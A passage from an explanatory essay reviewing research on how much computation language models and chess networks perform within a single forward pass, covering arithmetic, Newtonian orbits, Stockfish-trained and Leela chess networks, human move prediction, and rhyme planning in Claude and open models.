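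How well models learn arithmetic also depends on whether authors show their working. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained models on multiplication problems, some with the working written out and some with only the answer. It reports that the models quickly learned to write out the steps and answer correctly when every example included the working. When few examples did, accuracy stayed near 0% throughout this stage of training. Models may therefore struggle to learn even a method simple enough for schoolchildren from text that gives only results.

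Researchers can be too quick to blame depth for such failures. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model that wrote out the products of single digits correctly, then had to add as many as nine terms in one step. For 983 × 43, it answered 43,992 instead of 42,269. The paper concludes that six layers are too few for the addition. I doubt this, because the two-layer models of Bai and colleagues combined sixteen digit products. Those models did write the last digit first, though, while the six-layer model began with the leading digit, which can depend on every carry. Training the six-layer model to predict running totals would be a fairer test of its depth.

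### The wrong law of gravity

The models' wrong answers in the multiplication experiments made it obvious that they had not learned the method. But a model can also predict almost perfectly without learning the law behind its data. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from their elliptical orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits by a force that also applies to other kinds of motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's force law.

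They trained a 12-layer model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system was represented as a list of planetary positions, one week or six months apart, with every coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values. When the model predicted the next position in new solar systems, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the previous position.

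To find out what the model had learned, the researchers built an "inductive bias probe", which tests how a model generalises from a few examples of a new task. In Newton's theory, a planet's motion depends on its state, meaning the relative positions, velocities and masses. The researchers created 100 small datasets of 100 examples each, in which the correct output was a simple function of this state. They trained a separate copy of the model on each dataset and compared the copies' predictions for other orbits. If the model organised orbits by their Newtonian state, each copy would tend to give similar predictions for orbits in similar states, whatever function it had just learned. Instead, the copies often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

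The researchers also trained the model to predict the force between a planet and its star,

F = G m M / r²,

where G is a constant, m and M are the masses of the planet and the star, and r is the distance between them. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the others badly. Using a larger set of solar systems, the researchers then had a program search for the formula that best fitted the model's predicted forces. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was the cosine of the cosine of a number proportional to one of the masses, with no distance in it at all. When the same program worked on predictions from a simple method that had access to the true state, it found the correct law all five times.

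These formulas describe what the model did after further training on forces, and it may not have used any of them to predict positions. The force on a planet also depends on its mass, m, which no predictor could work out from the planet's path around a much heavier star, because the planet's acceleration, F / m = GM / r², doesn't depend on m. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by supplying two known forces from each test system. The probe gave nearly identical results when the two bodies had comparable mass, which suggests that missing information isn't the whole explanation.

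### Ellipses instead of forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the experiment turned positions into tokens. The model began with a random vector for each of the 7,000 coordinate values, so it had to learn that neighbouring values are close together in space. After training, the vectors still represented positions only imprecisely, which made it hard to compute distances, let alone forces.

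Liu and colleagues gave their own models the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the earlier positions during training to keep small errors from building up. They then measured how well a linear formula could recover physical quantities from the models' internal vectors, with a score of 1 meaning perfect recovery. In a model that could use the last 100 positions, the score was about 0.998 for the dimensions of the ellipse and 0.9 for the force. In a model limited to the last two positions, it was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force.

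Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. This is a small calculation, so the other models had enough depth to use forces. Training led them to fit an ellipse instead, which gave more accurate forecasts with 100 positions available because it was less sensitive to noise.

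An ellipse exactly describes the path of a single planet around a fixed star, and using it can save a great deal of serial computation. A planet orbiting a star like the Sun at 0.3 times the Earth's distance completes an orbit in 60 days, so it goes round three times in six months. Calculating its new position from the force would take many small steps, while the geometry of the ellipse gives it almost directly. The model trained by Vafa and colleagues may have failed to learn Newton's law, but the program that generated its training orbits, the "author" in this case, didn't calculate forces step by step either. It solved Kepler's equation instead.

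Newton's law would help with new tasks, such as predicting the motion of a rocket, but these tasks didn't affect the training loss. Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap with Othello, a game in which players capture each other's pieces on a board of 64 squares. They trained models on lists of moves, and the transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. When they trained models further to reproduce the board, the reproductions often contained errors that didn't change which moves were legal next, though those errors might matter a few turns later.

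The models therefore fail for different reasons. On four-digit products, training got stuck while the loss was still high. On orbits and Othello, the models' rules already worked well enough that replacing them would have reduced the loss only slightly. Too little depth doesn't explain either result well.

### Do larger models rely on rules of thumb less?

Nikankin and colleagues found much the same kind of heuristics in Llama 3 70B as in the 8B version, but the quality of the heuristics may still change with model size. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) asked seven Qwen2.5 models to multiply numbers up to 99 and answer with only the product. The table below gives the largest number up to which each model made no errors. The last column is the correlation between a model's accuracy and how often the problems' numbers occur in a large collection of web text. A high value suggests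 that the model has memorised common cases.

| Parameters | Accuracy up to 99 × 99 | No errors up to | Correlation with frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 55.0% | 0 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 billion | 75.9% | 20 | 0.20 |
| 3 billion | 79.3% | 15 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | 93.2% | 22 | 0.11 |
| 14 billion | 97.1% | 26 | 0.07 |
| 32 billion | 98.6% | 33 | 0.04 |
| 72 billion | 98.6% | 42 | 0.04 |

The errors also change with model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 42 for 1 × 21, which resembles reading the wrong entry in a table. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 1,006 for 34 × 29, when the correct answer is 986. Sato compares this to a carrying error and concludes that larger models rely less on memorised cases and more on the rules of arithmetic.

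There is good evidence that the models memorise less, but it is weaker evidence that they have learned long multiplication, because the answer 1,006 has the right last digit and is only 2% too high. A rough estimate combined with a last-digit rule would produce that sort of error. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's leading model at the end of 2025, got every product right up to 126 × 126 but answered 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. It also misjudged whether 11000 contains an even number of 1s, a question that needs very little depth.

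*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) found that larger models were more accurate on two-step calculations when they had to answer without written steps. But no model tested, up to 14 billion parameters, could solve problems with four or more steps this way. When the researchers let models write out their steps on these longer problems and then altered one, the larger models were more likely to carry the change through to the answer, and they almost never corrected it without saying so.

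## Chess moves: minutes of human thought predicted in one pass

The free chess website Lichess publishes its players' games and ratings, and the clock shows how long players thought about each move. Most of these games are blitz, in which each player has about three to five minutes for all their moves, so the data include many moves that took a few seconds and few that took several minutes.

Chess programs much stronger than any human can also evaluate the moves, so researchers can separate finding the best move in a position from predicting the move a particular person played there.

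### Twenty-four years of search

Stockfish finds good moves by searching. It tries a move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, and scores the positions at the end. It works backwards from those scores, assuming each side picks its best move. With 30 legal moves per turn, looking three turns ahead already means 27,000 positions, so the program skips lines that can't affect its choice.

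In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (earlier titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a transformer could play chess without searching. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position. One copy of Stockfish running continuously would need about 24 years to produce the resulting 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning.

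They then trained a 16-layer transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. Given a position and one possible move, it outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chances. To choose a move, the network runs one pass for every legal move and picks the move with the highest expected value. The passes are independent, so they add almost nothing to the serial depth. By comparison, Stockfish's 50 milliseconds are 150 million clock cycles on a processor running at three billion cycles a second.

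The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Very little of this skill can come from memorization, because almost every game soon reaches a position that no earlier game contained. In one test, the network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, though only 1.33% of the 10,000 puzzle positions had appeared in training.

The network remained much weaker than Stockfish, which had taught it. In a tournament between programs, the network was rated 2299, while Stockfish, with the same 50 milliseconds per legal move, was rated 2711. By the usual rating formula, the network would score about 9% against Stockfish. Its Lichess rating against other programs was also only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than humans do and, unlike humans, don't resign lost positions. Ratings from games against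 humans and against programs may also not be comparable.

Some of the failures occurred because the network saw only the current position, not because it lacked depth. It couldn't detect when repeating a position was about to cause a draw. In winning positions, where several moves could all have a winning chance near 100%, it sometimes started one plan and then switched to another because it had no record of the first. The researchers fixed this by letting Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%, so the rating of 2895 includes a little search in positions that were already won.

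To see whether more layers would help, Ruoss and colleagues also trained smaller networks that differed in depth but had the same number of parameters. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Oddly, 4 layers did worse than 2. At this size, depth evidently stopped being the main constraint at around 8 to 16 layers.

### How training stores the results of search

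During training, the network receives one number per move from Stockfish, without the lines Stockfish examined, much as a language model receives the physicist's result without the notebook. Each training step changes the parameters to make Stockfish's estimate more likely. All positions share these parameters, so the step also changes the output for other positions with similar features. After millions of steps, the network's output for a new position draws on the searches that Stockfish ran on similar positions.

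This is amortisation, and its cost is easy to write down. Let C be the cost of a search, c the cost of choosing a move with the network, N the number of positions searched for training, and T the cost of the training itself. For M later positions, the network is cheaper than searching each one if

NC + T + Mc < MC.

Even if T and c were zero, M would have to exceed N, which is 530 million positions. Ruoss and colleagues' network is therefore inefficient as a chess program, and they call it impractically slow. It is more interesting as evidence that a fixed number of layers can approximate the result of a much longer serial computation.

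The approximation is least reliable where similar positions have different best moves. Moving one pawn by one square can turn a winning sacrifice into a blunder. Search detects the difference by playing out the moves, but a network that has learned from similar positions may not.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, repeats the process. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search uses both to decide which lines to explore. Developers then train the network to match the moves that the search favoured, so that the next search starts from better suggestions. Search still helped after this training. When Ruoss and colleagues tested a Leela network, it rated 2292 playing its top suggestion without search and 2858 with a search of 400 simulations.

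Newer networks have narrowed the gap. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter network on games in which an earlier network had searched 600 positions per move. When it played its top suggestion after a single pass, the new network was rated 2374, compared with 2299 for Ruoss and colleagues' network on the same scale, and it used less than a fiftieth of the arithmetic.

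Stored knowledge can also correct a search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports a game in which Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated its position as almost certainly winning. Its opponent, Leela with a transformer, had built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break, and the game ended in a draw. Leela was also searching, so the game doesn't show what its network could do in one pass.

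### Future moves inside a single pass

A network that plays well without external search might rely entirely on patterns in the current position, or it might work through some future moves between its first layer and its last. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of the second process in a 15-layer Leela network. The network keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could examine the vectors for the squares that future moves would use.

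The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information stored at h4.

The researchers tested this with activation patching, the method that Nikankin and colleagues used on arithmetic. They replaced the vector for one square at a time with the same square's vector from a slightly altered position, in which the solution no longer worked. In layer 10, replacing the vector at the third move's destination had an average effect equivalent to lowering the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. For the most influential unrelated square, the effect was equivalent to a drop from 50%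 to 37%.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries this information from the third move's destination to the first move's. In another intervention, the researchers set that single attention weight to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. The researchers also trained a simple probe to read the third move's destination from the network's vectors. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random parameters.

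This is strong evidence that the network uses information about future moves, but weaker evidence of how it finds them, since a familiar pattern of pieces might directly suggest both the sacrifice and the checkmate. The puzzles were also unusually hard, and the experiments followed only one line of play in each.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer and branching lines. The fifth move's square also affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle, and a probe could recover the seventh move's square, though not very accurately. In 609 positions with two roughly equal first moves, disturbing the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. Which attention heads mattered depended on whether the line ended in checkmate and which moves shared a square. Cruz could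 not rule out sophisticated pattern matching as an explanation.

Comparing several lines in this way suits a network with many parallel operations and few layers. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced the computation behind different candidate moves in a newer Leela network and found that much of it ran in parallel. In one position, the network gave a probability of only 28.8% to a move that was checkmate and 35.8% to another move, apparently because it gave too much weight to a defensive concern.

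### Solutions that the last layers discard

Such mistakes can occur even when the look-ahead works. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the vectors after each layer of Jenner and colleagues' network directly into a choice of move, skipping the remaining layers. Playing strength rose slowly at first and then very quickly, from a rating of 1117 after 12 layers to 1356 after 13, 1670 after 14 and 2268 after all 15. These ratings may understate what the earlier layers do, because training never required their vectors to be readable as moves.

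In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first, but the final output ranked a wrong move first. The researchers repeated the look-ahead tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and got similar results. The future moves were still represented and still influenced the output, but later layers raised the ranking of safer moves. Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involved a sacrifice.

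When Sandmann and colleagues altered the vectors after one late layer to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The same change raised accuracy on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

The training objective didn't favor these errors. When the researchers ran the search that normally supplies Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. But the network had probably never seen these positions in training, and avoiding danger is usually sensible in ordinary games. A rule of thumb can therefore outweigh a correct calculation in the same pass, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the network lacked the depth to find the right one.

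### The move this person played

Predicting a person's move differs from finding the best move, because people often don't play the best one. Maia, first released in 2020, used separate networks trained on the games of players at nine rating levels, from 1100 to 1900. Researchers measure such models by how often their top choice matches the player's move. The usual tests leave out the opening and moves made with little time left. *UniMaia* (2026) explains that this reduces noise from memorised openings and last-second scrambles.

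*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a 355-million-parameter transformer. Its input is the players' ratings followed by the game's moves in order, and it predicts the next move much as a language model predicts a token. The latest model, Maia-3, is by Monroe and colleagues. All the models below were tested on the same 884,049 positions from blitz games.

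| Model | Parameters | Search | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest the player's rating) | 92 million | No | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | No | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | No | 55.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | No | 57.1% |

OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 predicted human moves better than the first two Maias, even though it wasn't built for chess. One likely reason is that it could read the earlier moves, while they received only the current position. Monroe and colleagues found that giving Maia-3 the previous seven positions improved its predictions substantially, and that going back 31 brought no significant further gain. Earlier moves may reveal a player's plan, even though they hardly affect which move is best. In prose too, the earlier text already shows some of the thinking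 behind what comes next.

Nobody knows how far above 57.1% a perfect predictor could get. Two players with the same rating may choose differently in the same position, and so may one player on different days. Yudkowsky argued that predicting a particular person's mistakes takes detailed knowledge of that person. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports an average improvement of 0.5% from training Maia-2 further on individual players' games. Carlson's *Matilda* (2026) cites earlier work that gained four to five percentage points, but only for players with at least 5,000 games.

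Allie also predicts how long a player will think. Its predictions correlate with the actual times at 0.697, so they account for about half of the variation. They tend to be too short when players think for a long time, probably because people make most blitz moves in under five seconds. One pass can predict fairly well when a position will require thought, without doing the thinking or finding its result.

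### When search helps to predict people

Allie's developers added a short search that averaged 50 simulations per move, with more in positions where the model predicted a person would think for longer. Against players rated about 2500, Allie performed at 2136 without search, 2318 with a fixed 50 simulations per move, and 2528 when the number increased with the predicted thinking time.

Search raised Allie's playing strength by nearly 400 points against these opponents, but it raised Allie's overall accuracy in matching human moves only from 55.7% to 55.9%. Both kinds of search had the same accuracy. The gain in accuracy was small partly because search avoids errors that many players make, and the model has to predict those errors. Accuracy improved at ratings of about 2300 and above, where players make fewer errors that a short search would catch.

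Carlson studied still stronger players by combining Maia-3 with Stockfish. Maia-3 supplies its 16 most likely moves, Stockfish evaluates each one, and a small network uses the evaluations to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. For blitz players rated 3000 or more, the combined system's top choice matched the player's move 66.1% of the time, up from 60.1%, and the loss fell by 18.5%. A version trained on the same data without the evaluations showed that most of the benefit came from Stockfish's search.

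In Xu and colleagues' terms, Stockfish's evaluations contain usable information about these players' moves that Maia-3 can't get from the position in one pass. So part of Maia-3's loss came from missing computation rather than uncertainty about what the players would do. Even at this level, the move played is among Maia-3's 16 candidates 99.7% of the time, so the main difficulty is choosing among them. Having Stockfish search 21 turns ahead instead of 14 hardly changed the predictions.

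The evidence is weak in two rating ranges. Between 2500 and 2800, the combined system reduced the loss by less than 1%, but Stockfish had analysed only the slower games in that range, about 6% of the total, so the result is little evidence of whether search helps predict blitz moves at that level. Above 3000, accounts run by programs or flagged for breaking the site's rules made up at least three quarters of the raw data. Carlson removed them, which left 105 players, but any of these who secretly used an engine would make Stockfish look useful for predicting people.

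Human players may also do much of the work before the game. Carlson recalls the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's finding that chess masters calculate little more than weaker players. On this view, years of practice mostly change which moves occur to a player.

### Stronger than the players it learned from

A model trained only to predict weak players' moves can still beat those players. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained 50-million-parameter transformers on the written moves of Lichess games, without providing the board or the rules. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The first two reached ratings of around 1500, but the third didn't surpass its training data.

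The improvement depends on how the model turns its probabilities into a move. At temperature τ, it plays move m with probability proportional to p(m)^(1/τ), where p(m) is the probability it predicts for m. At a temperature of 1, it plays moves in the proportions it predicts for humans, while near 0 it almost always plays the most likely move. The two models exceeded their players only at low temperatures.

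Suppose that 40% of players would find the best move in a position, and the rest would make one of six different mistakes, 10% each. A model that predicts these players accurately plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1, 73% of the time at 0.5, and almost always near 0. Lowering the temperature favors the most common move, which here is the best one because the mistakes are spread over six moves.

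The same example shows why playing well and predicting well are different. The accurate prediction has an average loss of 2.5 bits on these players' moves. A model that gave 94% to the best move and 1% to each mistake would play much better, but its loss would be 4.0 bits because it gives too little probability to the mistakes. Lowering the temperature after training improves the choice of move, but a model that changed its predictions in the same way during training would have a higher loss.

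*Transcendence* proves a matching result for an idealised model that learns the average of its experts perfectly. At temperature 1, the model can't outperform the best of them. Lowering the temperature helps if the experts' errors differ enough that the right move is still the most common choice. If 45% of the experts made the same mistake and only 40% found the best move, the model would make the mistake every time at temperature 0.

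In the real games, most of the benefit came from relatively few positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, a temperature near 0 raised the average chance of winning after a move from 37.8% to 40%, but in some positions the gain was more than five percentage points. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve because its training games were less varied. The moves in that data set were more alike in common positions.

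So, as Yudkowsky argued, the ability of human authors doesn't limit a predictor's, but these models surpassed the players they learned from without needing deeper thought than those players. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors, and say it gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. A vote can only choose a move that some of the players would have made.

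## Rhymed couplets: how far ahead a model plans

A chess network must do all its lookahead in the pass that chooses the move, but a language model writing verse makes a new pass for every token, so it could choose a rhyme before a line begins and use that choice throughout the line. Poets often choose the rhyme first and build the line towards it. Rhyme also suits experiments, because researchers know where the planned word should appear and can check whether changing the plan also changes the words leading up to the rhyme.

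### How later tokens use earlier work

Suppose a model has the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break. By layer 20 of the pass at the line break, it might work out that the next line could end in "rabbit". It can't write that word yet, but later passes can read the vectors it has computed. After the model writes "His hunger was", layer 21 of the next pass can use the result from the line break to favour "like", which leads easily to an animal.

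Many passes can share work in this way, but information that moves to a later token through attention also moves up a layer. In a model with 62 layers, a result ready after layer 20 leaves 42 layers for everything that depends on it, however long the line is. Ten passes do ten times the arithmetic of one and could consider ten different rhymes, but they can't form a single calculation 620 layers deep. Only the written words go back to the bottom layer, and each carries very little of what the model computed.

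If the model is predicting someone else's couplet, its plan is a forecast of how the author will end the line. Suppose that "rabbit" and "habit" are equally likely endings, and that "like" comes next in 30% of the lines that end in "rabbit" and 5% of those that end in "habit". A model that considers both endings gives "like" a probability of 17.5%. If a model that ignored the rhyme gave it 5%, the forecast would save 1.8 bits when the next word is "like". Once "like" appears, the probability of "rabbit" rises to 86%, so the author's words gradually reveal the planned ending.

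### Preparation or useful traces

Later passes may use earlier results that the model didn't compute for that purpose. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In "pre-caching", a pass computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but will help with later predictions. In "breadcrumbs", each pass computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same results also turn out to be useful in later passes.

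Ordinary training can produce pre-caching because the loss at one token depends partly on vectors from earlier tokens. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j, and θᵢ the parameters as the model uses them at position i. The gradient, which determines how training changes the parameters, is

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ.

The terms with j = i improve each pass's own prediction, and those with j > i improve the vectors it leaves for later passes. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the j > i terms. These models can still read earlier vectors, but training never rewards them for making those vectors useful to later passes.

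The researchers first used an artificial task that makes preparation valuable. The model reads random numbers x₁, x₂ and so on. At position n, it usually has to output xₙ, but with probability p it has to output

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀).

A two-layer model can do this if its first layer computes the sine of each number as it arrives and its second layer adds up the last ten. Otherwise, the second layer has to compute ten sines at once. When the sum was always the target, the ordinary model had an error of 0.0074. The myopic model's error was 1.26, no better than always answering zero. With p at 1%, the model never needs about 90% of the sines, but ordinary training still led it to compute them in advance, and its error was less than a tenth of the myopic model's.

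The effect on real text was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Reading earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05, and only about 6% of that improvement depended on pre-caching.

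Pre-caching became more important with size across Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. That comparison is less clean because the researchers started from models that had already finished ordinary training, so part of the growing gap may reflect how much the switch to myopic training disrupted them. The passages were also 64 tokens long, which left little room for preparation over long distances.

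### The rabbit at the end of the line

The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 also examined its couplets in 2025. They had expected it to improvise each line and choose a rhyme only at the last word. Their tool separates a model's internal vectors into "features", patterns that each tend to respond to one concept. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the sound of "grab it" were already active at the line break between the two, and these activated features for both "rabbit" and "habit".

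When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which dropped the comparison beginning with "like" as well as the word "rabbit". They also added a feature for a word that didn't rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". They added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, the intervention worked only at the line break.

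This is strong evidence that Claude sometimes chooses an ending in advance and writes towards it. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may have improvised, or the tool may have missed the plan.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, from May 2026, reports that the newer Claude Opus 4.6 also plans "rabbit" ahead. The method translates internal vectors into readable text, which can identify a plan but is weaker evidence than changing the plan and seeing the line change.

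### An accountant and 985 couplets

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to the later one. A model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". But it would write "is" even without that representation, so this is only forward planning.

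The second condition excludes much of the earlier evidence. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models' vectors for a prompt. The probes could predict features of the coming response, such as its length, the characters in a story or the final answer to a multiple-choice question. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could also predict the future output of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although counting in twos requires no plan.

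The simplest test requires a model to plan one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", but only because "accountant" comes next. The test covered five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a". Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct.

Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article "an". Switching these features off made "an" less likely. In cases that a model had got wrong, strengthening them fivefold made "an" much more likely, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. In a related test, smaller models could work out that one dog remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog", because they didn't use the result early enough to choose the verb.

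To test planning over a longer span, Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 couplets from their first lines. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time and matched at least the vowel about 80% of the time. In the cases the researchers examined, it usually began the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that signal the end of a line of verse became active, and the model attended to the end of the first line to retrieve the rhyming sound.

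The researchers then replaced the features for that sound with features for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning, and also wrote different words before it. To test whether these words prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word and asked the model to supply it again with the new sound still active. The model produced the new rhyme just as often after the original words as after the rewritten ones, so there was little sign of backward planning.

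The models made some shorter plans. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers activated such features in unrelated stories, the models sometimes built a whole phrase around the word, and larger models did so more often. Plans of more than a few words were rare even at 14 billion parameters. But a model of that size is small by late 2026, and the results for Claude suggest that this is not a general limit.

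Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn planning late because they first learn simpler ways to reduce the loss. Teacher forcing may also weaken the training signal for planning, because a model that fails to plan incurs only some loss on "an" before the training text supplies the correct word. A model trained on its own writing has to continue from the "a" it wrote, so this kind of training may encourage planning more.

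### Planning or looking back

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion. They found signs of planning in all 23 open models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters and included Qwen-3 models. In one test, they took a second line that a model had written, removed its last word, and asked the model to complete it without the first line. One such line, "And stood for years, enduring every trick", had rhymed with "brick". Without the first line, the model could get the rhyme only from the remaining words of the second. Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance.

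This doesn't necessarily conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's result. They kept the first line in the prompt and the new rhyme active, which could have hidden a modest contribution from the other words. Maar and colleagues' test also counts a plan that begins two words before the end. They traced the rhyming mechanism in detail only in Gemma 2 9B, where two attention heads carried the rhyme to later tokens. Those heads usually affected the choice of word only towards the end of the line. Both sets of results would fit if most of these models chose the ending a few words in advance.

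Maar and colleagues also changed the rhyme by altering the model's vector for the last word of the first line. I think this is weaker evidence of planning, because altering the vector would change the rhyme even if the model had no plan and only looked back at that word when it reached the rhyme.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) separated these possibilities in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. A probe could predict the coming rhyme from the vector at the line break, and did so better in larger models. But when the researchers replaced that vector with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B often switched to the new rhyme. It did so 63% of the time at the most effective layer, though this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts. In the other models, replacing the vector at the line break had almost no effect, while replacing the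 one at the rhyming word worked well, so these models had information about the rhyme at the line break but did not use it there.

A successful rhyme is therefore poor evidence that a model planned it. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, which continued it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The model seems to have produced that word by combining the sound of "grab it" with the idea of compulsion in "had to".

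The same small model did sometimes plan when writing programs. One task was to compute the nth tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. A feature for the later "2" was already active when the model opened the first bracket. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model abandoned the formula and began a different calculation, which gave wrong answers. The model also switched between planning and improvising within a single program.

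### Longer plans in one pass

Choosing "rabbit" takes only a few dependent steps, because the model mainly has to match a sound and a subject. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested longer plans with Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task. The model had to name the first point on the path to a goal, so it couldn't spread the work over the tokens of its answer.

Small transformers, which had failed at this choice in the original experiments, now learned to look up to three steps ahead. After further training on the task, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only show examples in the prompt, managed seven with its written reasoning switched off. (A model passed at a given depth if it did detectably better than guessing, even by a small margin.)

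Training was again a tighter limit than the number of layers. Language models trained on problems with six or more steps never did better than guessing, but those trained on five-step problems could solve some with eight steps. Models taught to write out the path backwards from the goal solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

A model that writes out its steps doesn't need to compute the result far ahead. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), Xu, Yu and colleagues probed models during written reasoning. In one task, the model counted how often a digit occurred and said whether the total was even or odd. The probe's accuracy at predicting the final answer stayed near 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then exceeded 90%. On easier questions, the early vectors sometimes roughly indicated the answer.

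### A rap battle written in an hour

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* says that a person may take an hour to write a rap battle that a model has to predict on the fly. Kulveit and another commenter replied that people can also rap on the fly. An hour of writing presumably produces better lines, but the writer spends some of that hour finding rhymes, which a trained model may find in one pass.

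The couplet experiments suggest that the rhyme is often one of the easier parts to predict. When a model reaches the end of the second line, it can look back at the first for the sound. A plan is more useful for the words leading up to the rhyme, where the open models were weakest. Even for those words, a good forecast of the ending would be enough without a plan. The forecast is harder if the rapper wrote the punchline first and then a line to set it up, because a model would have to anticipate the punchline to predict the set-up well.

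In the couplet experiments, the models wrote their own second lines, and any suitable rhyme counted as a success. Predicting a rapper's verse, by contrast, means giving high probability to the particular words the rapper chose. To test Yudkowsky's example more directly, researchers would measure a model's loss on each word of improvised and carefully written verses, then measure how much that loss rises when they suppress the features for the planned ending.

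## Exam questions answered with no written working

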